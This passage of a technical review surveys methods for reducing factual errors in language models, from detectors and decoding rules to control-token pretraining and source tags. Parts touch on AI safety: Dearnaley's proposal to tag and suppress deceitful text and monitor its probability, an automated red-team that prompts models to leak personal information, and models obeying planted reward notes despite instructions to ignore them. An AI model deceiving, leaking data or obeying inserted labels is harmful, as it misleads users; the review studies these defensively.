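Resampling needs no outside source, so it can only find answers that the model already tends to give. Suppose that the system redraws a birthplace until the detector accepts it, and that the detector flags 72% of wrong draws and 10% of correct ones, independently each time. If the model writes the right city with probability $q$, the accepted city is right with probability

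$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q+0.28\,(1-q)}$$

A model that is right 75% of the time would improve to 91%, but one that is right 10% of the time would reach only 26%.

The system also has to go back far enough to correct the original error. Huang points out that once a wrong name is in the text, changing the tokens after it may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. He adds that fair comparisons should give every method the same number of tokens or the same time, since a method that can revisit its mistakes has chances to correct them that a single pass lacks.

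*Token-Guard* (2026) describes how to catch a bad token before it enters the text. The system scores each candidate using the model's hidden states, joins accepted candidates into segments, scores those too, and repairs or discards weak segments. *HALMES* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, uses two thresholds to avoid reacting to stray scores. Its program starts intervening only after the score has exceeded the higher threshold several times, and stops only when the score falls below the lower one. This rule could miss a wrong year that raises the score on only one token, the pattern encouraged by Obeso and colleagues' span-max loss.

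Other systems revise claims after the model has finished them. RARR, one of the methods in Huang's review, searches for evidence and edits claims that disagree with it, but an edit can change the original sentence's intended meaning. CoVe has the model check its own draft by writing and answering questions about it, so the check has the same knowledge gaps as the draft. *Features as Rewards* adds probes that grade a model's corrections and retractions.

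### Choosing the next token differently

Two older methods, greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, pick tokens without using a score for factual errors. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text, so most systems add some randomness. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9.

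Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that this randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where fewer words can make the sentence true. Their factual-nucleus sampling lowers $p$ with each token:

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ falls and $\omega$ is its lowest value. With $p=\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the limit is 0.9 at the first token, 0.53 at the sixth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 at the start of each sentence.

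In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the city is the sixth word. If each word is one token and the model gives Warsaw 70% and Paris 30%, ordinary nucleus sampling writes "Paris" three times in ten. Factual-nucleus sampling always writes "Warsaw", because 70% exceeds the limit of 53%. If the model instead gave Paris 70%, factual-nucleus sampling would always write "Paris".

Lee and colleagues tested it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, now obsolete, which continued prompts that state a fact:

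| Method | Names absent from the reference article | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, $p=0.9$ | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The first measure counts a name as an error if it doesn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, so some of the names counted as errors may be correct. Factual-nucleus sampling achieved most of the accuracy gain of greedy decoding and lost much less diversity. At the same level of diversity, it made fewer errors than nucleus sampling with a lower fixed $p$, so reducing randomness late in the sentence worked better than reducing it throughout.

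Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, instead had a different model generate the tokens that state facts. They had noticed that chat training can damage a model's recall. With greedy decoding, Llama 2 70B answered 91% of TriviaQA questions correctly after pretraining but 83% after chat training.

In collaborative decoding, the chat model proposes each token, and a classifier predicts whether it is a "critical token", such as part of a name, date or number. If it is, the system replaces it with the pretrained model's most probable token; otherwise, the system keeps it. The classifier learned from answers in which Llama 2 70B Chat had marked the critical tokens, about 11% of all tokens. Nobody had to fact-check these answers, because the marks show where an answer states a fact, whether or not the fact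 is true.

When asked which artist married Jane Asher in 1981, the chat model answered Paul McCartney, with or without sampling, but collaborative decoding gave the correct answer, Gerald Scarfe. Compared with ordinary sampling from the 70B chat model, collaborative decoding raised accuracy from 82.5% to 88.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.4% to 51.9% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

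The second model added little factual accuracy when Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. Collaborative decoding raised the FActScore from 58.0 to 63.9, but greedy decoding with the chat model alone reached 63.8. Collaborative decoding did keep the text as varied as ordinary sampling, but it required running three models. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be unnecessary if newer training no longer damaged recall.

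Work on choosing tokens has continued, and 19 of the 23 works that Huang lists under this heading date from 2024 or later. Many of them compare two predictions and favor the tokens that gain probability between them:

$$s_t(w)=a_t\log p_+(w)-b_t\log p_-(w)$$

Here $p_+(w)$ is the preferred prediction for token $w$, $p_-(w)$ is a reference prediction, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are weights. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a supplied passage. DoLa compares predictions from the last layer with those from an earlier one. In Jin and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, DoLa scored 70.1% on TriviaQA, slightly above greedy decoding's 69.7%.

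A token can gain probability for bad reasons. Suppose a passage wrongly says Curie was born in 1869. With the passage, the model gives 1869 a probability of 60% and 1867 a probability of 30%. Without it, the probabilities are 5% and 80%. With equal weights, context-aware decoding strongly favors 1869 because the passage made it twelve times as probable, so the answer becomes more faithful to the passage but is false.

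Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, another method in the review, lets the system decline to answer without a separate detector. It computes one prediction from memory, one with the supplied passage and one from a prompt that asks the model to abstain. If the model is confident in neither its memory nor the passage, the method gives the third prediction most of the weight. But it relies on the model's own confidence, so the system would still state a falsehood that the model confidently remembers.

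*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) comes closer to using $V_t$, the probability that unfinished text will turn out right. When the model is uncertain, a probe estimates how well the solution would turn out after each plausible next token, and the system picks the token with the highest estimate. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by 4.3 points to 54.5%, although the true gain could plausibly be between 0.6 and 8.3 points. The test did not measure factual accuracy.

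### Marks the model writes itself

A model could also mark its own reliability in the text. It could replace a doubtful detail, such as a city or date, with a special token that means "I don't know", or keep the claim and add a confidence figure after each sentence. Reading these marks requires no access to activations, and they stay with the text when someone copies it.

Training can encourage a model to state its confidence accurately by applying a penalty of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For claims that are true 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its actual success rate. Someone still has to decide which sentences are true, so the problems of annotation remain.

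Larger models may write more reliable marks. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was substantially better than Llama 3.1 8B at finding errors in its own long answers, although the models they tested were poor at this task.

Some of the adapters that Obeso and colleagues trained for error detection also made Llama 3.3 70B write warnings, although warnings were not a training target. When asked to name a referee, the original model confidently gave a wrong name. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added, "but I cannot confirm this, a more reliable source would be needed." It was also more cautious about giving lithium to a breastfeeding patient. These are a few selected examples, and the effect appeared only when the probe read the last layer and the penalty for changing the model's writing was weak.

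Marks that signal support can mislead as well. *HoT* (2025) has models tag the parts of an answer that refer to facts in the question, and it raises the concern that these tags make wrong answers more convincing. As a possible remedy, the paper has Gemini 3 Flash rate its confidence in each tag. The model gave low ratings to 13.8% of the tags in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones. But it gave high ratings to 73% of the tags in wrong answers, so a reader who relied on the ratings would often be wrongly reassured.

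### Showing the scores to readers

Highlighting doubtful text requires less precision from a detector, because a person makes the final decision. If one entity in ten is wrong, the best probe flags 16% of the entities at a 10% false positive rate, and a reader who checks only those finds 72% of the errors. About 3% of the unflagged entities are still wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. That assumption is especially risky with detectors that look for inconsistent answers, because they miss errors that the model repeats confidently.

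Most controlled studies measure what readers think of the highlights, not how many errors they find. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments with 208 participants in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw a source text and an answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers had written the answer, about half of which was wrong, and set its factuality scores by hand. Participants preferred a version with a color behind every phrase, from red for doubtful to green for reliable, and found it easier to check than the plain text.

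Participants also trusted the model more when they saw the scores, even though half of the answer was wrong. They may have been rewarding its openness, but higher trust is only useful if it helps them reject the false parts. Everyone saw the plain version first, so the order could explain some of the change. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports that trust fell among people who had first thought the answer accurate and rose among those who had doubted it. The scores may have corrected both groups, but extreme first ratings also tend to become more moderate when people rate something again.

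Hiding doubtful text may increase trust more than highlighting it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 people answers in which the doubtful parts were highlighted, removed or made vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the answers more when the doubtful parts were removed or vague, and rated their quality about the same. But human annotators had identified the false parts, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. With an automatic detector, hiding would remove some correct details and leave some errors, and readers would have less chance to notice either.

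There is some evidence about how people use highlights, as well as how they feel about them. Highlighting uncertain tokens helped programmers make more focused edits in a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues. Do and Geyer report that participants in related work by Vasconcelos were confused about why an AI would highlight its own mistakes.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *U-Lens* whether readers need more than highlights. They first watched 12 people read long answers and mark what seemed doubtful. The readers questioned single details, whole sentences, paragraphs and the connections between facts, and they were often unsure how much to mark. Very specific details made them suspicious. U-Lens therefore groups doubtful passages, ranks them by priority, explains the concern and suggests what to do next.

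In a second study, 18 people checked answers with limited time or effort, using both U-Lens and a version with only confidence cues. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding. Both versions marked uncertain text, so the comparison shows the value of organizing the marks but doesn't test whether marks alone are better than none.

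## Does text generated under a "true" label become more accurate?

A detector evaluates words after a model has chosen them. In Trott's proposal, the software sets the label to "true" first and holds it there while the model writes. A short calculation gives an upper limit on what this clamping could achieve, and a few experiments suggest roughly how close real models come to it.

### How clamping changes the probabilities

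Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $x$ when no label guides it. The probability that a passage both reads $x$ and has the label "true" equals $p(x)\,p(\text{true}\mid x)$. It also equals $p(\text{true})\,p(x\mid\text{true})$. Setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid \text{true})=\frac{p(\text{true}\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{true})}\;\propto\;p(\text{true}\mid x)\,p(x)$$

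The denominator is the same for every text, so clamping multiplies each possible text's probability by the chance that such a text has the label "true", then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise describes training with control tokens as an approximation to internet text conditioned on what people prefer.

Suppose a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Paris" 60% of the time and "Warsaw" 40% of the time. From its labelled training text it has also learned how often sentences like these have the label "true":

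| Completion | Probability without a label | Chance of the label "true" | Product | Probability after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warsaw | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Clamping turns a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right. It works here because the model predicts labels better than it chooses cities. If both sentences had a 0.5 chance of the label "true", the products would be 0.30 and 0.20, and rescaling would return the original 60% and 40%. A label only selects among things the model might have written anyway, so it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training text.

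Clamping multiplies the odds of "Warsaw" against "Paris" by the ratio of the two label probabilities, 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the model had started with "Warsaw" at only 1%, clamping would have raised it to about 4%.

A model could well be better at predicting reliability labels than at writing accurate text. A misconception that appears more often than its correction in the training data stays more probable after ordinary training, even if the two tend to appear in recognisably different kinds of text. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to show that a model's activations contain information about errors that the model had not used to avoid them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a control token would make the model use that information.

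Nothing in the formula makes informative text more likely. Suppose the model writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "Warsaw" 30% and "Europe" 20%, and that their chances of a "true" label are 20%, 90% and 98% respectively. Clamping raises "Warsaw" to 48% but also raises the vaguer "Europe" to 35%.

Avoidance can begin earlier in the sentence. Applied to one token at a time, Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{true})=p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\frac{p(\text{true}\mid x_{\le t})}{p(\text{true}\mid x_{<t})}$$

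where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $x_{\le t}$ also includes that token. If the labels were always right and the model had learned them perfectly, the fraction would be $V_t$, the probability that the unfinished claim will turn out true, divided by its value one token earlier. Model B, the invented model that usually got Curie's birthplace wrong, wrote "Warsaw" only 10% of the time. Since $V_t$ was 0.13 before the city and 0.96 after "Warsaw", clamping would raise "Warsaw" to about 73%. But $V_t$ had already fallen from 0.78 to 0.15 at the word "born", so the clamped model would write "born" only about a fifth as often. Part of its gain in accuracy would come from changing the subject.

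Trott preferred labels because he distrusted rewards, but the two can aim at the same result. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalizes moving away from the original model. Korbak shows that if the reward is $\log p(\text{true}\mid x)$ and the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal outcome is exactly the clamped distribution. Halving that weight would square the ratio of 4.5 and raise the probability of "Warsaw" from 75% to 93%. The training procedures do differ, and Trott's worry about a system that learns to control its own reward is about the procedure.

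### Where the label goes and which text has one

Software can use a label placed *before* a sentence to steer the sentence as the model writes it. If the label comes *after* the sentence, the model learns to estimate whether what it has just written is true, and the software has to use that estimate to accept or reject drafts. It could keep each draft with probability $p(\text{true}\mid x)$ and otherwise have the model write another. In the first Curie example, it would keep 48% of drafts, and 75% of those would contain "Warsaw". This gives the same result as clamping, but the model has to write about twice as much text.

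The amount of text each label covers can also vary. Earlier work on conditional training, the general method behind Trott's proposal, typically put one control token in front of a whole document. Korbak, Shi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) that a token before each sentence or line worked substantially better. Labeling individual tokens would be more precise, but putting a control token before every word would roughly double the length of the text.

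Most text in a large corpus would be "unknown", since nobody could check it all. The model can still learn facts from the unlabelled part, but the "true" label then mixes two things, whether anyone checked a passage and whether it passed:

$$p(\text{true}\mid x)=p(\text{checked}\mid x)\;p(\text{passed}\mid\text{checked},x)$$

Suppose annotators check 10% of encyclopedia-style sentences and 1% of forum-style sentences. A false encyclopedia-style sentence that would pass 20% of checks has a 2% chance of being labelled "true", while a correct forum-style sentence that would pass 90% of checks has only a 0.9% chance. Clamping would then favour the false sentence by more than two to one, because the model would have learned which style annotators check more often. Choosing at random which passages to check would prevent this. Dividing each completion's probability under "true" by its probability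 under "false" would also work, because the rate of checking cancels out, but the model would have to run twice for each token.

Annotation errors matter less here than for flagging falsehoods, because an annotation system like Obeso and colleagues' makes far fewer mistakes in its "true" labels than in its "false" ones. If 10% of entities were wrong, a model that imitated the "true" text perfectly would get only about 2.5% wrong. But many correct entities would also be labeled "false", probably including obscure ones that are hard to confirm, and the model would become less likely to mention them.

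A falsehood in the prompt is harder to handle. Suppose a user writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris and asks about her childhood there. Without a label, the model might go along with the error 90% of the time and correct it 10% of the time. If a reply that goes along with the error has a 0.2 chance of being labelled "true" and a correction has a 0.9 chance, clamping the label to "true" raises corrections to 33%, so the model still usually repeats the error. The software also has to label the user's sentence. Labelling it "true" would make the model more likely to build on the mistake, since sentences labelled "true" in training would seldom contradict one another. "Unknown" is safer, and "false" would be the most helpful, but only a detector or a person could supply that label.

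### Control tokens in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text, which was small enough to repeat pretraining many times. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line. They put a control token meaning "good" before each segment that scored above a threshold, and one meaning "bad" before the rest. To generate text, they started with the "good" token and blocked the model from producing the "bad" one. They left about 1% of sentences without a control token, which slightly improved the model's general ability, perhaps because ordinary text then differed less from the training data.

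The researchers tried this on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following PEP8, a style guide for Python code. They compared it with ordinary pretraining, filtering (discarding the worst documents), and three methods that reweight or penalise bad segments.

A scorer gave samples from the ordinarily pretrained model an average probability of 0.0141 of being offensive. With control tokens, the average was 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. Filtering was the strongest competitor and did better on PEP8 violations, but for personal information and code it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method, which the researchers used as a rough measure of lost ability. After further training on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, models with control tokens did about as well as ordinary ones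 (71.4 against 72.1 for the models trained on offensive language, and 72.5 against 72.1 for those trained on personal information).

Labels helped more when they were present from the start. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with control tokens throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. In another test, a second language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output and improved them over ten rounds. After ten rounds, the model with control tokens leaked as much personal information as the later-finetuned model had leaked after one, but its leaks were still increasing and showed no sign of levelling off.

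None of the three tasks was factual accuracy, although falsehoods come first in the paper's list of things that people don't want models to imitate. This matters because an insult, an email address or a badly formatted line is recognisable from the text alone, so even a small model can learn which text gets the "bad" token. But nothing in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" shows that it is false. The same scorers supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn to produce text that the scorers rate well, but it doesn't test whether those ratings were right. In his thesis, Korbak lists truthfulness among the open problems and suggests that progress on it may require new training objectives.

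### Dearnaley's case for more tags

In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Roger Dearnaley (2023) argued that the method should carry over to larger models and more abstract behaviour. His main example is deceit. A classifier would put tags around every sentence in the training text whose writer is deceiving someone or recommending deception. The trained model would then write the opening tag before any deceitful passage, so the software could prevent these passages by setting that tag's probability to zero.

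Dearnaley considers this labelling easier than catching a deceitful AI, because the classifier only has to detect deceit by people who wrote in the past and mostly weren't trying to fool it. A strong language model could do the labelling or train a cheaper model to do it. He points out that reading the whole corpus once with GPT-4 would already cost less than training a model of that size on it.

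The software could also lower a tag's probability instead of banning it, and change the setting from one use to the next. Invention counts as creativity in a novel but would be a dangerous hallucination elsewhere, so he also proposes tags for fiction, opinion and high-stakes text. Before the software suppresses the deceit tag, it could record the tag's probability. A sudden rise would be a sign that a prompt was pushing the model towards deceit.

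This recorded probability resembles a detector's score, but it comes before the passage it describes. At the start of a sentence about Curie's birthplace, a well-trained model could estimate how often such sentences turn out false, but it couldn't yet determine which city it would write. Also, blocking a tag helps only if the model reliably writes the tag before bad text. Where the classifier missed deceitful sentences, the training data contains deceit without the tag, which the model can also learn to produce.

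A classifier for deceit also shouldn't flag honest mistakes, such as a statement that Marie Curie was born in Paris by someone who sincerely believes it. Tagging false statements would require a classifier that checks facts instead of recognising a manner of writing. Dearnaley acknowledges other limits: somebody has to list the categories in advance, skilled attackers can probably fool any classifier, and every change to the tags requires another round of pretraining. He suggests trying changes by finetuning first.

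### Tests with the facts in the input

Researchers in data-to-text generation, where a model turns a table into prose, had already used labels of this kind to reduce factual errors. Their standard dataset, WikiBio, pairs the information boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the articles' opening text. About 62% of the opening texts contain information that is not in the box, so a model trained on WikiBio learns to add unsupported details.

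Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, gave every training example a tag for how much unsupported content it had. One way to measure this was the share of words in the sentence that don't appear in the table. The other compared two models trained on the same sentences, one of which also read the table. With $s$ for the table, $y$ for the sentence and $\hat y_t$ for the table-reading model's guess at token $t$, the score is

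$$\text{hal}(s,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_t\neq y_t \;\text{ and }\; p(y_t\mid y_{<t})>p(y_t\mid y_{<t},s)\big]$$

Filippova's score counts the tokens that the table-reading model did not predict and gave a lower probability than a model without the table did. Suppose a table lists a woman's profession as writer but omits her nationality. After "is a", the table-reading model gives "writer" a high probability, so it gives "French" a lower probability than the other model does. Filippova divided the scores into five bands, each with its own tag, and generated text with the tag for the band with the lowest scores.

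People then rated 200 descriptions from each model:

| Model | Fluent | Faithful to the table | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tags made the text much more faithful, and with the second kind the model still covered as many table entries as before. Imitating clean examples does not fully explain this improvement. When Filippova trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of the data by word overlap, its precision on an automatic measure was 76.3, hardly above the untagged model's 75.9, and its recall was 37.7, compared with 42.0 for the untagged model. The model with word-overlap tags, which trained on the noisy examples as well, reached a precision of 79.5 and a recall of 40.9.

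Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, objected that a single tag for a whole sentence loses information. One WikiBio sentence reads, "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist." The table gives his name and sport but not his date of birth or nationality. A tag calling the sentence 80% hallucinated would penalise the correct parts as well as the unsupported ones.

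Their labels therefore apply to words. A name, adjective or number scores 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise, its score depends on how often it occurs with the same table entry elsewhere in the dataset, and a word whose count is halfway between the lowest and highest useful counts scores 0.25. A program then divides the sentence into statements that each express one idea, and averages the scores within each statement so that all its words have the same label. This avoids marking only half a date as supported. Scoring words by co-occurrence is riskier because "French" often accompanies a birthplace in Paris, so it could score well for a person whom the table never calls French.

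To use these labels, Rebuffel and colleagues split the text-generating part of the model into three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table supports everything except "Italian". When the model trains on the supported words, the content and fluency branches each have a weight of 0.5 and the hallucination branch has a weight of 0. For "Italian", the content and hallucination weights are swapped. The fluency branch is always active because unsupported words must fit the grammar too. Anyone generating text can then set the weights, for example to switch the hallucination branch off. The researchers report fewer hallucinations on WikiBio with no loss of fluency, and say the method also worked on a deliberately degraded version of another dataset, ToTTo.

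In both studies the input includes the evidence, so the model can learn the difference between supported and unsupported words by comparing the sentence with the table. When a model writes from memory, it can compare the sentence only with its own knowledge.

### Requesting a level of accuracy

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested control over the accuracy of text that a model writes from memory. In their task, Factuality-Controlled Generation, a user asks for a biography and names a level of accuracy, such as 80%. The answer succeeds if at least that share of its claims is correct according to FActScore, which checks them against Wikipedia. The answer should also be as detailed as the accuracy requirement allows.

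No training data of this kind existed, so the researchers made some from Mistral 7B's own answers. The model wrote a biography, and GPT-4 split it into claims. Mistral then judged whether each claim was true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence in the claim. A program deleted the least confident claims one by one until the rest met the requested level of accuracy, as measured by FActScore. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where possible. Repeating this at ten levels for 500 people gave 3,302 training examples and 396 validation examples.

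An invented case shows what these examples teach. Suppose that a biography has 20 claims, 12 of them correct, and that the model's confidence is a fair but imperfect guide to which ones are wrong:

| Requested accuracy | Claims kept | Correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 80% | 11 | 9 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 |

Here the last wrong claim ranks fourteenth, counting from the least confident. The program therefore has to delete 14 claims, eight wrong and six correct, before the text passes the strictest test. The 90% and 100% levels coincide because a text with fewer than ten claims can only be 90% correct if it contains no errors.

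On 183 new people, the trained model met the requested level more often than the original one:

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training clearly taught the model to respond to the requested accuracy level, and its average accuracy rose with that level. But it still missed the target in more than three-quarters of cases at every level. If each person had one biography, the improvement at 80% amounts to five people, 34 instead of 29, which could easily be chance. Oddly, a user who wanted 80% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography without errors also satisfies a request for 80%.

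Gong and colleagues report that the trained model gives slightly more detail than the untrained one at the same accuracy. They graph how detail declines as accuracy rises but don't give the number of claims at each level, so it is hard to judge how much detail is lost for the 23.6%. The paper also defines detail in two ways, once as the number of correct claims relative to length and once as the number of all claims, right or wrong. The second definition would count additional errors as more detail.

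The instruction to give information with, for example, 80% confidence is ambiguous. A model could reasonably interpret the figure as a threshold for each claim rather than a share of the whole answer. Mistral 7B is also old and small, and newer models may follow such an instruction better without training. Even so, the method works as Bayes' rule would suggest. The training examples contain only what Mistral had written itself, so the model can learn only which of its claims to leave out.

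### Following the label instead of the task

A model that has learned to use a label can also rely on it too much. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, finetuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Every training question marked the correct option "(Reward: 5)" and each of the others "(Reward: 0)". The models learned to answer with the correct letter, so every training answer was right.

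At test time, the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option. The models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models finetuned without notes. When the notes were absent, the models finetuned with notes answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so they could still do the task. A developer who tested them only on questions without notes would not have noticed that a note could override their answers. The effect was the same when the notes used a nonsense word, "Florp", instead of "reward".

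Telling the models to ignore the notes hardly helped. With that instruction, Qwen3 8B still followed the misplaced note on 97% of questions and Gemma 2 9B on all of them. Qwen3 also followed other marks it had not seen in training, such as a "high" quality label (80%) or a star rating (91%).

Dependence on the notes grew with their reliability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced note 5% of the time when the training notes had marked the correct option in half of the questions, and 95% of the time when they had always marked it. Its accuracy without notes fell only from 91% to 86%. The loss was much greater on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions. Accuracy without notes was 81–87% after training with the half-reliable notes and 32–41% after training with perfect ones. Jia and Wu suggest that reading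 the note may be easier to learn than solving the problem, but they didn't test this explanation.

These experiments do not test clamping. Their notes point to one answer among several, whereas a "true" token applies to whatever the model writes next, so the model still has to work out whether "Warsaw" or "Paris" is right. The results are more relevant to labels on text that the model reads. If sentences marked "true" in training are nearly always safe to rely on, a model may learn to accept them without using what it knows. A false sentence could then mislead the model more with a "true" label than without one, whether the document was mislabeled or a user inserted the control token.

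Noisier labels might weaken this dependence, since Jia and Wu's models followed unreliable notes less. Developers could measure the dependence with the same kind of test. They would put the same false sentence in a prompt with a "true" label before it, with a "false" label, and with no label, then count how often the model repeats the error in each case.

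## Can reliability be marked by source instead of claim by claim?

Checking claims one at a time takes a lot of work, but a developer could mark each document with its source with very little effort, because most large training corpora come from web crawls that already record the address of every page. The source helps indicate reliability, since a sentence from an encyclopedia is more likely to be true than one from an anonymous forum.

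Good sources make mistakes and poor sources are often right, so a single rating for a whole source would mislabel many claims, just as a single rating for a whole document does. A source tag avoids this by naming the source without rating it. But the model then has to learn during training how reliable each source is, and apply that to claims that no other text confirms.

### Tags that change what a model learns

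*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn reliability by source. The researchers finetuned Pythia 2.8B, a small, now obsolete model, on questions about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Separate training texts, called definitions, each linked an alias to a person. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the alias. The two main tags were random strings, so the model couldn't have learned from pretraining which one was more reliable.

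In the first stage, the tags differed only in whether their definitions fit the questions. If a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen", but if a definition with the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" described somebody else. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. The researchers then asked untagged questions about these aliases. The definitions were now correct for both tags, so a difference in accuracy would show that the model had absorbed more from one kind of definition than from the other.

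The model answered more accurately about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't skipped the unreliable ones. The second stage didn't reward it for treating the two kinds differently. Unlike clamping, which uses a label to change what a model writes, the tag changed what the model learned from a text.

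Real sources are never perfectly reliable or unreliable, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted correct definitions. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same. It distinguished them more as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones, even though the training questions contradicted those wrong definitions. A model trained this way on real sources might therefore keep an encyclopedia's rare mistakes even when other texts contradict them.

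When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was larger, but the model did better with a third tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one. This could mean that the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, though they are unsure why it happened. When they combined the two training stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

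They also have no conclusive explanation for the main effect. The first stage may change how the model learns from each tag, so that learning a definition with the reliable tag moves the model further towards the right answers about that alias than learning one with the unreliable tag. Their measurements support this, since the parameter changes for definitions and matching questions were more similar in direction when the definitions had the reliable tag. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size, but weakened when each training step used more examples. It also depended on word order, and generally appeared only when the person's name came last.

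All the experiments used toy datasets, in which "reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training data rather than true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could support one another and make a bad source seem reliable.

### Web addresses in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used real sources and far more text. Its method, MeCo, puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model reads the address but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works without addresses. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

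A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with both stages on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7%. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match that score, so MeCo used 33% less data. Gao and colleagues found improvements at four model sizes and on three collections of web text, but trained each model only once.

The ten tests mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, so the average is a poor measure of whether the model repeats falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about popular misconceptions, MeCo scored 38.5% and the ordinary model 35.2%. But the ordinary model scored 37.8% when trained on more data, and with only 817 questions, the differences could be due to chance.

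To find out what the addresses contribute, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The average was still 56.7%, so the model didn't need the meaning of a name like "wikipedia". With short topics generated by another model, such as "technology leader biography", the average was 56.6%. Keeping only the end of the address, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2%. They conclude that the main role of the tags is to group related documents.

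The random strings alone don't rule out that the model learned how reliable each source was, because the alias experiment also used random strings as tags. The topics are better evidence for grouping, because a document's topic reveals less about its accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn more from useful groups, or may just organize the text better without learning anything about its quality, but they did not determine which explanation is right.

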